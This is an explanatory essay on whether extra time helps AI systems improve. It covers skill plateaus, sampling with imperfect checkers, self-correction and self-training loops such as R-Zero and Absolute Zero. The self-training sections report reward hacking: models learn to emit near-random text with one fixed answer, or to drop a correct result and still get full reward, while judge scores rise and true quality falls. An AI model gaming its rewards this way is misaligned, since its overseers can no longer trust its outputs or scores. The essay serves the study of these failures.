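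About 70 games later, after a plateau of several hours, the same student's flying, aim and score all got worse for an hour. In the next hour, the score rose sharply. The student was now far more often weakening the fortress, waiting for a mine, shooting it and then finishing off the fortress within a second. Destefano and Gray infer that the dip came while the student was working out a new flight path that made this easier, and that this caused it. Another student found a further refinement after 25 hours of play. The game's designers had not anticipated these strategies.

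These are only two players, and the logs don't record what either was thinking. But the bad idea in game 74 and the good one later both lowered the score at first, so the student could not have known from the drop alone which to keep. Any learner would face the same difficulty.

In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 learning curves, each covering 500 exercises, from people playing brain-training games made by Lumos Labs, where Hardy worked. Two or three power curves joined end to end most often described a person's progress best. Scores dropped immediately at 78% of the joins, but in more than 80% of cases the new curve overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Scores also rose after joins without a drop, so a dip is common but not necessary for improvement.

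Donner and Hardy inferred from the curves that players had changed strategy, without seeing what they did. Their procedure found a false join in 18% of smooth simulated curves. The data also include only people who completed at least 500 exercises, so anyone who tried a new method, did badly and gave up before then is missing. The 80% success rate may therefore be too high for learners in general.

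Changing methods can achieve more than any amount of practice with the old one. Suppose the learner in the worked example switches after 1,000 attempts to a method whose floor is 5 seconds instead of 10. If B and a stay the same, the new method will be slower than the old one would have been for about the first 230 attempts. After about 1,200 attempts, it will be faster than the old method would have been after a million.

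### Arrested development

Many people never reach the dip because they have no reason to leave the plateau. In *The Influence of Experience and Deliberate Practice*, Ericsson (2006) explains that beginners concentrate on understanding a task and avoiding gross mistakes. With experience, they make fewer mistakes and need to concentrate less. For everyday skills such as typing or driving, they are usually good enough after less than 50 hours, and the skill then becomes automatic. It takes little effort, but they have lost much of their control over how they do it, which makes it hard to change.

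In Ericsson's account, experts keep improving by using deliberate practice to build more detailed mental representations of what they are doing, which let them continue to adjust it. If they give up this effort, their skill becomes automatic too soon and stops improving, which he called "arrested development".

Ericsson also writes that performers tested monthly or yearly improve gradually, with no abrupt jumps. This need not contradict Gray, because the leap in Space Fortress happened within an hour or two of play. A yearly test would not separate it from everything else the player learned that year.

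In 1921, Edward Thorndike tried to explain why clerks who added numbers every day were much slower than they could have been. He thought that people have too many other things to improve, don't know how to direct their practice, or don't care enough. A machine might not have the first or last problem, but it could still practise the wrong thing.

Forgetting could also cause plateaus, even in people who use good methods and try hard. Someone who learns ten facts a day and forgets 1% of what they know each day will level off at 1,000 facts, because at that point they forget ten a day. More years on the same schedule would not raise the total. *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, combines forgetting with interference, in which similar memories get mixed up. A bad doctor might keep only five diseases apart, and a great one fifteen.

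An AI agent's saved notes would not fade in this way. But according to the essay, neural networks, the kind of system behind today's AI models, are prone to interference too. For example, one image generator turned any picture containing a reindeer into a Christmas scene with Santa.

### What it takes to leave a plateau

If learners stop improving because their method is poor, more time helps only if they use it to change the method. They have to notice that a better one might exist, try it, and keep using it through the initial drop in performance. These studies all followed people, so any comparison with AI is an inference.

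An AI agent's biggest advantage would probably be in trying new methods. It could run many copies, each testing a different method while another carried on with the old one. This would also make the dip easier to tolerate, since a failed experiment would use only computing time. The Space Fortress player gave up on an idea after one bad game, but a thousand copies could each test a different idea for fifty games. Copies help much less when each trial takes weeks and depends on the one before.

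The dip in performance after switching to a new method may in one respect be worse for an agent than for a person. People become more fluent at the method as they repeat it, but an agent with fixed weights can improve only through its notes and tools. If the new method starts out worse than the old one, it may stay worse until someone retrains the model.

It is harder to say whether an AI would be good at noticing that a better method exists. A model that has read about many ways to do a task has alternatives to consider. But people often discover that they are on a plateau by seeing someone else do better, and a learner ahead of everyone else can't make that comparison. When it stops improving, it can't tell from its own results alone whether it has reached a plateau it could get past or a limit.

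In chess endgames, the best moves are known. *Towards Precise Measures of Individual Performance in Complex Tasks* describes a study that compared people's moves with the best ones and found that even very strong players were more likely to make mistakes when few of the possible moves were good, so they evidently still had room to improve. Few tasks have such a benchmark, and without one, a learner can find out whether it is stuck only by trying other methods and getting results it can trust.

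## What does extra time buy a model when nothing checks its answers?

The simplest way for a model to use extra time is to attempt the same problem again. Each attempt can produce a different answer because language models choose their words partly at random. Repetition requires only computing power, so an AI with unlimited time could make many attempts. But it would then have to pick one answer, and a model can't always recognise a right answer it has produced.

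### Two hundred attempts at one problem

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting a problem right on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one right answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each try (p = 0.02) and makes 200 independent tries (k = 200), it has about a 98% chance of producing the right answer at least once.

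Without anything to check its answers, a model can't identify the right one even if it has produced it. A common substitute is majority voting, where the model submits its most frequent answer. If a model is right 2% of the time, makes one tempting mistake 30% of the time, and scatters the rest of its errors, then 200 attempts will include about 4 right answers and about 60 instances of the tempting mistake. In 10,000 attempts, the figures are about 200 and 3,000. The model therefore submits the wrong answer, and a longer run only makes this more certain.

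In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured separately how often a model produced a right answer and how often a right answer could be picked out. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, attempt 128 maths problems 10,000 times each. Between 100 attempts and 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the share for which voting or a learned scoring model picked a right answer rose at best from 40.50% to 41.41%. For more than half the problems, the model had produced a right answer that neither method could pick out. This is strong evidence against the idea that time alone is enough.

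Repeated attempts helped far more when a good checker was available. The same researchers gave another model a set of real software bugs and used each project's own tests to check its fixes. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt per bug to 56% with 250.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A proof checker passes only valid proofs, but most checkers let some wrong answers through. Take the model that is right 2% of the time and give it a checker that passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right with probability

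p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

When the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers (f = 1%), it passes the 2% of attempts that are right and another 0.98% by mistake, so about 67% of accepted answers are right. When f is 5%, only about 29% are. Making more attempts doesn't change these percentages, though it makes the checker more likely to accept something.

The table shows how often the model submits a right answer if it picks at random from the answers the checker accepts and submits nothing when the checker accepts none.

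| | 10 attempts | 200 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 18% | 98% | 100% |
| Checker passes 1% of wrong answers | 18% | 67% | 67% |
| Checker passes 5% of wrong answers | 15% | 29% | 29% |

After only ten attempts, the three checkers would be hard to tell apart. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the general version of this calculation and finds that forecasts that leave out the checker's mistakes are badly wrong at large numbers of attempts.

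Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit in practice. They had models write short programs, accepted the ones that passed a benchmark's original tests, and then ran a much more thorough set of tests on those programs. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even with unlimited attempts. When the researchers added a penalty for each faulty program a model submitted, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing were free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard problems the first program to pass the original tests is more likely to be wrong. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted however many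 solutions a model generated.

Several checkers would help if they made different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each pass 1% of wrong answers would both pass only one in 10,000, and about 99.5% of the answers they accepted would then be right. But AI judges are far from independent. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight AI judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to competition maths questions, and a third of these answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements rather than one made almost no difference here, but on graduate-level science questions it filtered out a quarter of the wrong answers that a single judge would have passed, and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points.

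A fixed checker can also become less reliable as the model improves. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed a benchmark's tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early chatbot model, to 31% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o made fewer mistakes. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' findings, because they measured the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. If a model is right nine times in ten and 31% of its errors pass, about 97% of its accepted programs are right. Even so, an AI that improved over a long period would have to keep re-examining the tests it relied on.

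### When attempts fail together

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. That is reasonable for a single problem if the model starts afresh each time, but the formula can give the wrong result when people put in an average success rate over many problems. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of solving each of half its problems and no chance on the rest, so its average is 2%. With 200 attempts at each problem, it will solve about half of them, whereas the formula predicts 98% from the average.

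Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the 128 maths problems in 27% of attempts on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. It eventually solved most of these with thousands more attempts, so its chance of solving them was tiny but not zero.

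Models seem unable to solve some problems no matter how many times they try. Brown and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of eight older models, on competitive programming. None of them solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, and the researchers suspect that their training data contained too little code.

Adding other models gives limited help, because different models tend to fail on the same problems. Of 500 software bugs that 175 agent systems had tried to fix, 26 were never fixed. Attempts also stop being independent when an agent reads its earlier ones, which may help it avoid a mistake or lead it to repeat one.

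### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

A model can also use extra time to reread its answer and look for errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to do this with 200 primary-school maths problems. It got 191 right at first, 183 after one review and 178 after two. When the researchers stopped it from revising answers that were already right, it reached 195.

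Reviewing its answers can hurt a model that is already good, because it has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. Suppose its accuracy is A, it fixes a fraction c of its wrong answers, and it spoils a fraction b of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − A)·c − A·b. At 95.5% accuracy, the model has about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so to break even it must be about 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Telling the model which answers are right sets b to zero, so reviewing can no longer lower its accuracy.

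Adding critics didn't help either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each problem. With nine responses in total, debate got 83.0% of the problems right, while a vote among nine separate answers got 88.2%.

Those findings came from 2023 models, and later work has revised them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fix their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. If so, self-correction would not necessarily get easier as models improve. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that unaided review still helps somewhat when a model checks its work against explicit requirements, as opposed to reviewing open-ended reasoning. But *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports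 that in the best-known method of repeated self-criticism, progress levels off after a few rounds.

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two methods from 2025, SCoRe and S²R, that do this with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may review its work well with nobody checking, but something had to supply the rewards during training. The model itself can supply them, though this creates other problems.

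Most researchers have stopped relying on unaided self-criticism. Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system bases its corrections on something outside the model, such as the result of running code or a fact it has looked up. They rank feedback signals from proof checkers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom, and find that the demonstrated improvements follow that order. The pattern comes from comparing papers on very different tasks, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the checker.

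### Four thousand open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the manuscripts cover roughly one in eleven. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved.

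Most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In 2023, GPT-4 did worse at primary-school problems when it reviewed its own answers. Three years later, a model could work alone for hours and prove things nobody had known. Thinking without outside help evidently helps a strong model far more than the 2023 results suggested, at least in mathematics.

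But the model also missed some of its own errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues counted another 14 papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

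About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. An obvious way to write the theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

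Of the 290 results with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, and some of the code proves only intermediate results. An expert can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the formal statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. So even with the best checker available, people still have a lot to check.

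### Longer runs

An agent can also spend its time on one long run, trying things out and building on whatever works. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. Each task, such as making a piece of code run faster, had a numerical score. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents, and with 32 hours, split over several attempts, they scored twice as high.

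In most of these tasks, participants could measure their score as they worked. The agents fell behind despite this good feedback, so a missing checker can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), which asks agents to reproduce AI research papers from scratch, found a similar crossover. An agent built on the model o1 led early on, but human researchers overtook it after about 24 hours.

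Both tests used models that are now badly out of date, and a current agent would keep improving for longer. One of the largest results in OpenAI's October release, about how evenly prime numbers are spread, did not come from the company's standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computing. If they are right, long runs now help with at least some very hard problems, though a single success doesn't show how quickly the benefit of extra time shrinks.

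Over weeks or months, an agent would also have to carry lessons from one task to the next. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to keep those lessons in notes. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (Hu, 2026) studies agents that encounter each task only once, as they often would in the real world, where actions may be irreversible. After each task, the system adds what it has learned to a playbook that the agent reads before the next one.

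This kind of note-taking suits AppWorld, a benchmark whose tasks resemble one another and repeatedly use the same software. Hu tried to improve the notes further by giving the part of the system that writes them its own memory, but found no reliable gain. With a smaller model, the notes grew much longer and the agent did worse. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, agents with notes did not consistently beat agents without them.

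Hu then examined 74 Toolathlon tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had a fault in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also had good evidence of a mistake by the agent. Hu chose these tasks because agents failed them, so they don't show how common such faults are overall. But an agent that drew a lesson from each failure would often have changed something it had done properly, much as the typhoid doctor grew surer of a false theory with every patient. The study is a master's thesis on one family of methods, and better note-taking may help more, but it would not fix misleading scores.

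### What thinking can get out of data

Information theory explains why some questions yield to more thought and others don't. Let X be a fact about the world, D the data a model has, and T anything the model works out from D. If D is the model's only connection to X, then

I(X; T) ≤ I(X; D)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The rule, called the data processing inequality, means that conclusions drawn from data can't contain more information about a fact than the data does. If someone tosses a coin in a sealed room, a model that thinks for a thousand years will still have an even chance of naming the side that landed up.

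Random guessing doesn't tell a model which answer is right, just as listing every simple law of gravity doesn't show which one is true. A model's 200 attempts at a question about the world may include the right answer, but if its data can't settle the question, only a new observation or experimental result can show which attempt that is.

But the inequality covers everything the data imply, including what nobody has worked out yet. The billionth digit of π follows from the definition of π, so anyone who knows the definition has, in this sense, all the information they need, but they still have to do the calculation. The same is true of all mathematics, which is how OpenAI's model could settle open questions without new observations. Extra thinking time helps when the answer already follows from what the model knows but is hard to work out.

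Defenders of the time argument can reply to Kelly that people may have drawn only a small part of what existing data imply. No human has read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature, and a model that has read much of it could connect findings that no single person has seen together. Don Swanson, an information scientist, did this by hand in 1986. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others reported that blood flows less easily in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that cuts off circulation to the fingers. Swanson found nobody who had connected the two findings, and he proposed fish oil as a treatment. A small trial published three years later found that it helped some patients.

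There could be a very large number of such discoveries waiting, but nobody can count them without first working them out. The papers Swanson read could only make the treatment plausible, and a trial on patients was needed to show that it worked. A model that drew a thousand equally plausible treatments from the literature would be in the same position as the model with 200 answers to a maths problem, except that each check would take months.

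## Can an AI improve by practising against its own judgement?

Unlike an agent's notes, self-training can change a model's weights. The model produces its own tasks, answers or rewards, and software uses them to update the weights. If this could continue indefinitely, an AI with enough time would not need a teacher. The usual example is a program that learned board games by playing against itself.

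### AlphaZero's perfect referee

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, without studying any human games. It began by moving at random and played only against itself. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), it used the same design for all three games and became stronger than the other leading programs in each. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which would take someone playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

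For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability *p* for every legal move and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. The program then looks ahead through possible continuations and gives each move a new probability π. This is usually a better guide than *p*, because it takes account of what happens next. At the end of the game, the rules fix the true result *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, training reduces

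(z − v)² − Σ π·log p

The first part brings the network's prediction closer to the game's actual result. The second brings its initial rating of each move closer to the search's result, so the next search starts from better ratings. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second in its chess match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program that examined 70 million. AlphaZero still won, so self-play had evidently taught it which positions were worth examining.

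AlphaZero had no teacher, but it had far more feedback than any human player gets. The rules score every game correctly and automatically. They also determine exactly which position follows each move, so the program can look ahead without mistaking what a move would do. Its opponent is always as strong as it is, so even as a beginner it wins about as often as it loses and can learn from the results, whereas someone attempting a proof far beyond their ability fails every time.

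### Setting its own problems

Researchers have copied this set-up for language models, using one copy of a model to set tasks and another to solve them. *LongZero* (2026), which applies the idea to reasoning over long texts, traces it back to AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the tasks concern short computer programs:

1. The model, acting as task-setter, writes a program and an input for it.
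2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that fail.
3. The system hides the program, the input or the output, and the model, now acting as solver, tries to supply the missing part.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, with separate rewards for setting tasks and solving them.

The solver earns a reward for each right answer. If it succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the task-setter earns 1 − *s*, or nothing if *s* is 0 or 1. A task that the solver never gets right earns nothing because it may be impossible. One that it gets right twice in eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it gets right seven times earns 0.125. This rewards the model for setting hard problems that it can still sometimes solve. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights this way, and their benchmark scores rose by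 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

The researchers supplied no questions or answers, but they did supply Python, which shows what a program does even when the model predicted something else. The word "self-improvement" can obscure this outside check. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an automated loop that runs without continuous human supervision, and its definition allows outside checkers.

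R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no outside checker. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how R-Zero's solver answers each question several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The task-setter's reward is 1 − 2|*s* − ½|, where *s* is the share of answers that agree with the majority, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is therefore highest when half the answers agree with the majority, but this agreement may be unrelated to whether the answers are correct.

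Yet R-Zero did slightly better than Absolute Zero in a comparison by Yu and colleagues. Across nine benchmarks, R-Zero raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights from 41.9 to 48.2, while Absolute Zero raised it to 46.9. For a model with 8 billion weights, R-Zero raised the average from 49.9 to 53.7, and Absolute Zero raised it to 52.8. The comparison is rough, because five of the benchmarks were in mathematics, Absolute Zero practises only on code, and Yu and colleagues took its scores from another paper. But it shows that a model can learn something useful from its own majority vote, at least for a while.

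### Rewarding agreement

A model can learn from a vote among its own answers because its most common answer is right more often than a single answer is. But the model in the previous section made the same mistake more often than it answered correctly, so the vote would reward that mistake every time and never reward the right answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most common answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

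Suppose a model gets 40% of single attempts right, and its most common answer is right on 55% of questions. If practice on one question had no effect on the others, training the model to give its most common answer would raise its accuracy to 55% and no further. It would then be wrong every time on the other 45%, including questions it used to get right occasionally.

Real models can do better than this, because what they learn on one question helps with others. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model with 7 billion weights on test questions without giving it the answers, and its majority vote became more accurate. In their main experiments, the model answered each training problem 32 times and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority. On two of three sets of problems, it did about as well on new tests as a copy trained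 with the true answers. At its best, it scored roughly twice as high as the original model on all three.

On the third and hardest set, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the copy trained with true answers kept improving. When performance collapsed, the reward the model gave itself jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This strategy maximizes the reward because the reward depends on the model's answers agreeing with each other. Performance also collapsed on one of the easier sets when training ran longer.

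*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model trained on science questions with the same kind of reward. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a certain concentration, the model correctly worked out 68.4 g, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward. The model could still do the calculations, but training had taught it to leave the result out of its final answer.

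Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping the training at its peak, which they find by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers. This works, but those known answers are designed feedback. *Co-rewarding* (2025) avoids known answers by using the model's answers to one version of a question to reward its answers to a reworded version. This makes it harder for the model to learn to earn rewards by merely agreeing with itself. Three models with up to 8 billion weights declined sharply under plain majority voting but stayed stable under this method, though nobody has shown that the stability lasts indefinitely.

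### The gap between solving and checking

Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. Many problems share this difference between checking and solving, and self-training depends on it. If a model's answers are right a fraction *a* of the time, and the answers it picks out as its best are right a fraction *c* of the time, it has something to learn as long as *c* is larger than *a*. Suppose each round of training closes a share η of the gap:

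a(next) = a + η·(c − a)

With *a* at 40%, *c* at 55% and η at one half, accuracy rises to 47.5%, then 51.3%, then 53.1%. After ten rounds it is within 0.02 points of 55%, and a million more rounds would add almost nothing. To improve further, the model has to get better at checking as well as at solving. AlphaZero could keep improving because looking ahead found better moves than the network suggested on its own, and game results, decided by the rules, corrected errors in both.

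The kind of mistake a checker makes can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If its errors are random, right answers are rewarded three times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours them and the errors only slow it down. But if it always accepts the same 30% of wrong answers, a model that learns to produce those will be rewarded every time, compared with 90% of the time for right answers. A model judging itself is especially likely to have this problem, because it tends to accept the mistakes it makes most often.

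Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, using a large model as a stand-in for true human preferences and smaller models as imperfect judges of them. As training went on, the true quality of the answers followed the curve

R = d·(α − β·ln d)

where *d* measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the judge. Quality rises until ln *d* = α/β − 1 and then falls, even though the judge's scores keep improving. A better judge moves the peak higher but doesn't remove it.

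One way round this is to train the judge too, as Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) do in *J-Zero* for both mathematics and open-ended tasks such as creative writing. They train the judge on pairs of answers where they have an independent reason to expect one to be better, because learning from its own scores would be circular. The solver's answer should be better than the task-setter's, since only the solver has practised answering. Similarly, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks should be better than one written in a single attempt.

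When the judge learned along with the solver, scores rose through all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked at the second. When the judge stayed fixed, the solver kept pace with this full system for three rounds and then levelled off. For the model with 4 billion weights, the average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended tasks.

This is the best evidence that an AI's judgement of its own work can improve, but the judge was an existing reward model, which other developers had already trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The assumptions behind the pairs also fail sometimes. When Chu and colleagues asked a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the answers, the assembled ones won only 21% of the time in the first round, though this later rose to between 70% and 80%. The ten rounds also gave the solver only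 150 training steps. Shafayat and colleagues' model was still improving after that many steps, although steps in the two experiments are not directly comparable.

### Running out of useful problems

A perfect checker doesn't help much if the model stops learning from the questions. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on a model with 4 billion weights and tested it on 500 maths problems it had not trained on.

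| Round | Right on a single attempt | Right at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

The eleven rounds after the peak made the model much worse. It was also losing alternative ways to solve problems, so giving it extra attempts could not make up for the decline. Six self-training methods, including Absolute Zero, followed the same pattern of rise, plateau and decline.

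Wang and colleagues argue that a model stops learning when its new data contain nothing it hasn't already absorbed. To measure this, they train a small language model on the text from one round and see how well it predicts the text from the next. If *L* is the average difficulty of predicting a piece of text, the "learnable information gain" is

C = L(new) − L(old)

If the small model fits the old data exactly, C equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds (a measure of how different they are) plus the change in entropy, or variety. In the R-Zero run, C fell to zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Stopping each of the six methods when C stayed low raised their average final accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%, less than a percentage point below the result of stopping at the best moment. This rule requires no answer key, so a system could apply it to itself.

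But C measures novelty, and new text can be wrong. A model that suddenly began writing random characters would produce a large C, at least in the first round. The rule also determines only when the system stops. To get further improvement, Wang and colleagues added problems from outside, which raised the average maths score by another 2.1 points.

R-Zero penalises questions that share too much wording, but its task-setter can still set the same kind of problem in different words. In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026), software sorts questions into 128 groups by meaning and rewards the task-setter more for questions in neglected groups. The resulting model beat five other self-training methods on six of seven maths benchmarks. The system generates its own questions, but it still relies on people's work for the groups, which come from about 12,500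 existing competition problems.

Yu and colleagues mixed in human-written questions directly. Adding about 2,300 questions, 1% of a collection of 232,000, delayed the plateau and raised the 8-billion-weight model's average score from 53.7 with R-Zero to 55.1. With 5% of the collection, it reached 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of a model trained on the whole collection. A small amount of outside material may therefore replace a great deal of teaching.

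Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* that self-play has a deeper limit, because it made the Absolute Zero models more likely to find solutions already within their reach without clearly adding new ones. The trained models did better than the originals when each model had only a few attempts at a problem. With many attempts, the originals did as well or slightly better.

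They also offer a proof that self-play cannot produce solutions to which the original model gives zero probability. In practice, language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so the obstacle is that training cannot reward a solution that never turns up. A good sequence of problems might overcome this. AlphaZero started by playing chess at random, with practically no chance of playing a whole game like a master, but each small improvement brought the next within reach. In the experiments on language models, the practice problems have not yet had this effect, at least for the two small models Chae and colleagues tested.

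### Collapse under an accurate grader

Training can also go wrong when an external grader checks the model's work. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them only when the grader accepted their code. In one run, a model with 7 billion weights improved from solving 25% of problems to solving 81% in 50 training steps, but by step 200 it solved almost none. Penalties for changing the weights too much did not prevent such collapses. Lin thinks the training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model's behaviour until its general programming ability broke down.

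That was a single run, but the same rise and fall recurred when Lin trained models in ten consecutive blocks of 20 steps. The 7-billion-weight model ended at 11.8% on average. Stopping each block near its expected peak raised this to 22.2%. A different update rule, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same problem, gave 20.7%. But with either update rule, the model lost about 17 percentage points between the peak of a typical block and its end.

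Lin's models were small and the basic training method was crude. The copy that Shafayat and colleagues trained with true answers improved steadily over a longer run, so collapse is not inevitable when the rewards are accurate. But an agent that tried to train its own successor would have to get both the training method and the checker right, and notice a decline early enough to go back to an older version.

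### Which checkers support lasting improvement?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues sort checkers into four levels, from the most reliable to the least:

| Checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Proof checkers and similar formal tools | Few tasks can use them |
| Running code, test suites and benchmarks | Wrong answers can pass |
| Trained or prompted AI judges | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to gaming |
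| The model's confidence or agreement with itself | Easiest to game |

A system with a proof checker can practise indefinitely without accepting a false proof. Further down the table, checkers become less reliable but apply to more tasks, so a model would most need to rely on its own judgement for the skills with the fewest good checkers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are among the systems that use the top two levels. They propose programs, score them automatically and build on the best. AlphaEvolve's discoveries included faster code for Google's AI infrastructure.

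Chen and colleagues call the match between this ranking and demonstrated improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. One person classified all the papers. Mathematics and programming, the tasks with the best checkers, also give language models a great deal of material to learn from. R-Zero's small lead over Absolute Zero goes against the ranking, though it comes from short runs. The ranking fits longer runs better, because a weak checker may do little harm until the model learns to exploit it.

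The survey also describes a study of self-play, which found that training is stable only if there is control over which data enter the training set and the reward is tied to something real. If either condition fails, training usually collapses. Theoretical work also predicts that a system will degenerate if the share of outside information in its training falls towards zero. But real systems rarely need to be cut off from outside information completely, and nobody knows how little is enough.

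### Would larger models keep going?

Almost all these experiments used models with half a billion to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading models have. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few direct comparisons of how long models of different sizes keep improving. Its models learned to use software tools by setting and solving their own tasks. Over five rounds, the smaller models generally peaked around the third, then levelled off or declined, while the model with 3 billion weights was still improving at the end.

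However, the larger model gained only 4.5 points over three rounds, from 44.0 to 48.5, while a model half its size gained 23 and almost caught up. Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero, but in Yu and colleagues' tests R-Zero added 6.3 points at 4 billion weights and only 3.8 at 8 billion. Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks, since a model that starts with a high score has less room to improve. The evidence therefore only suggests that larger models keep improving for longer, and it falls well short of showing that they would never level off.

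A much larger model might judge its own work better and think of more varied problems, which would ease two of the main causes of collapse. But it might also be better at finding answers that satisfy a faulty judge. Published research does not yet show which effect would be stronger. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories choose to publish about their work on self-improvement. A company that had kept a large model improving against its own judgement for hundreds of rounds would have good commercial reasons to keep the method secret.

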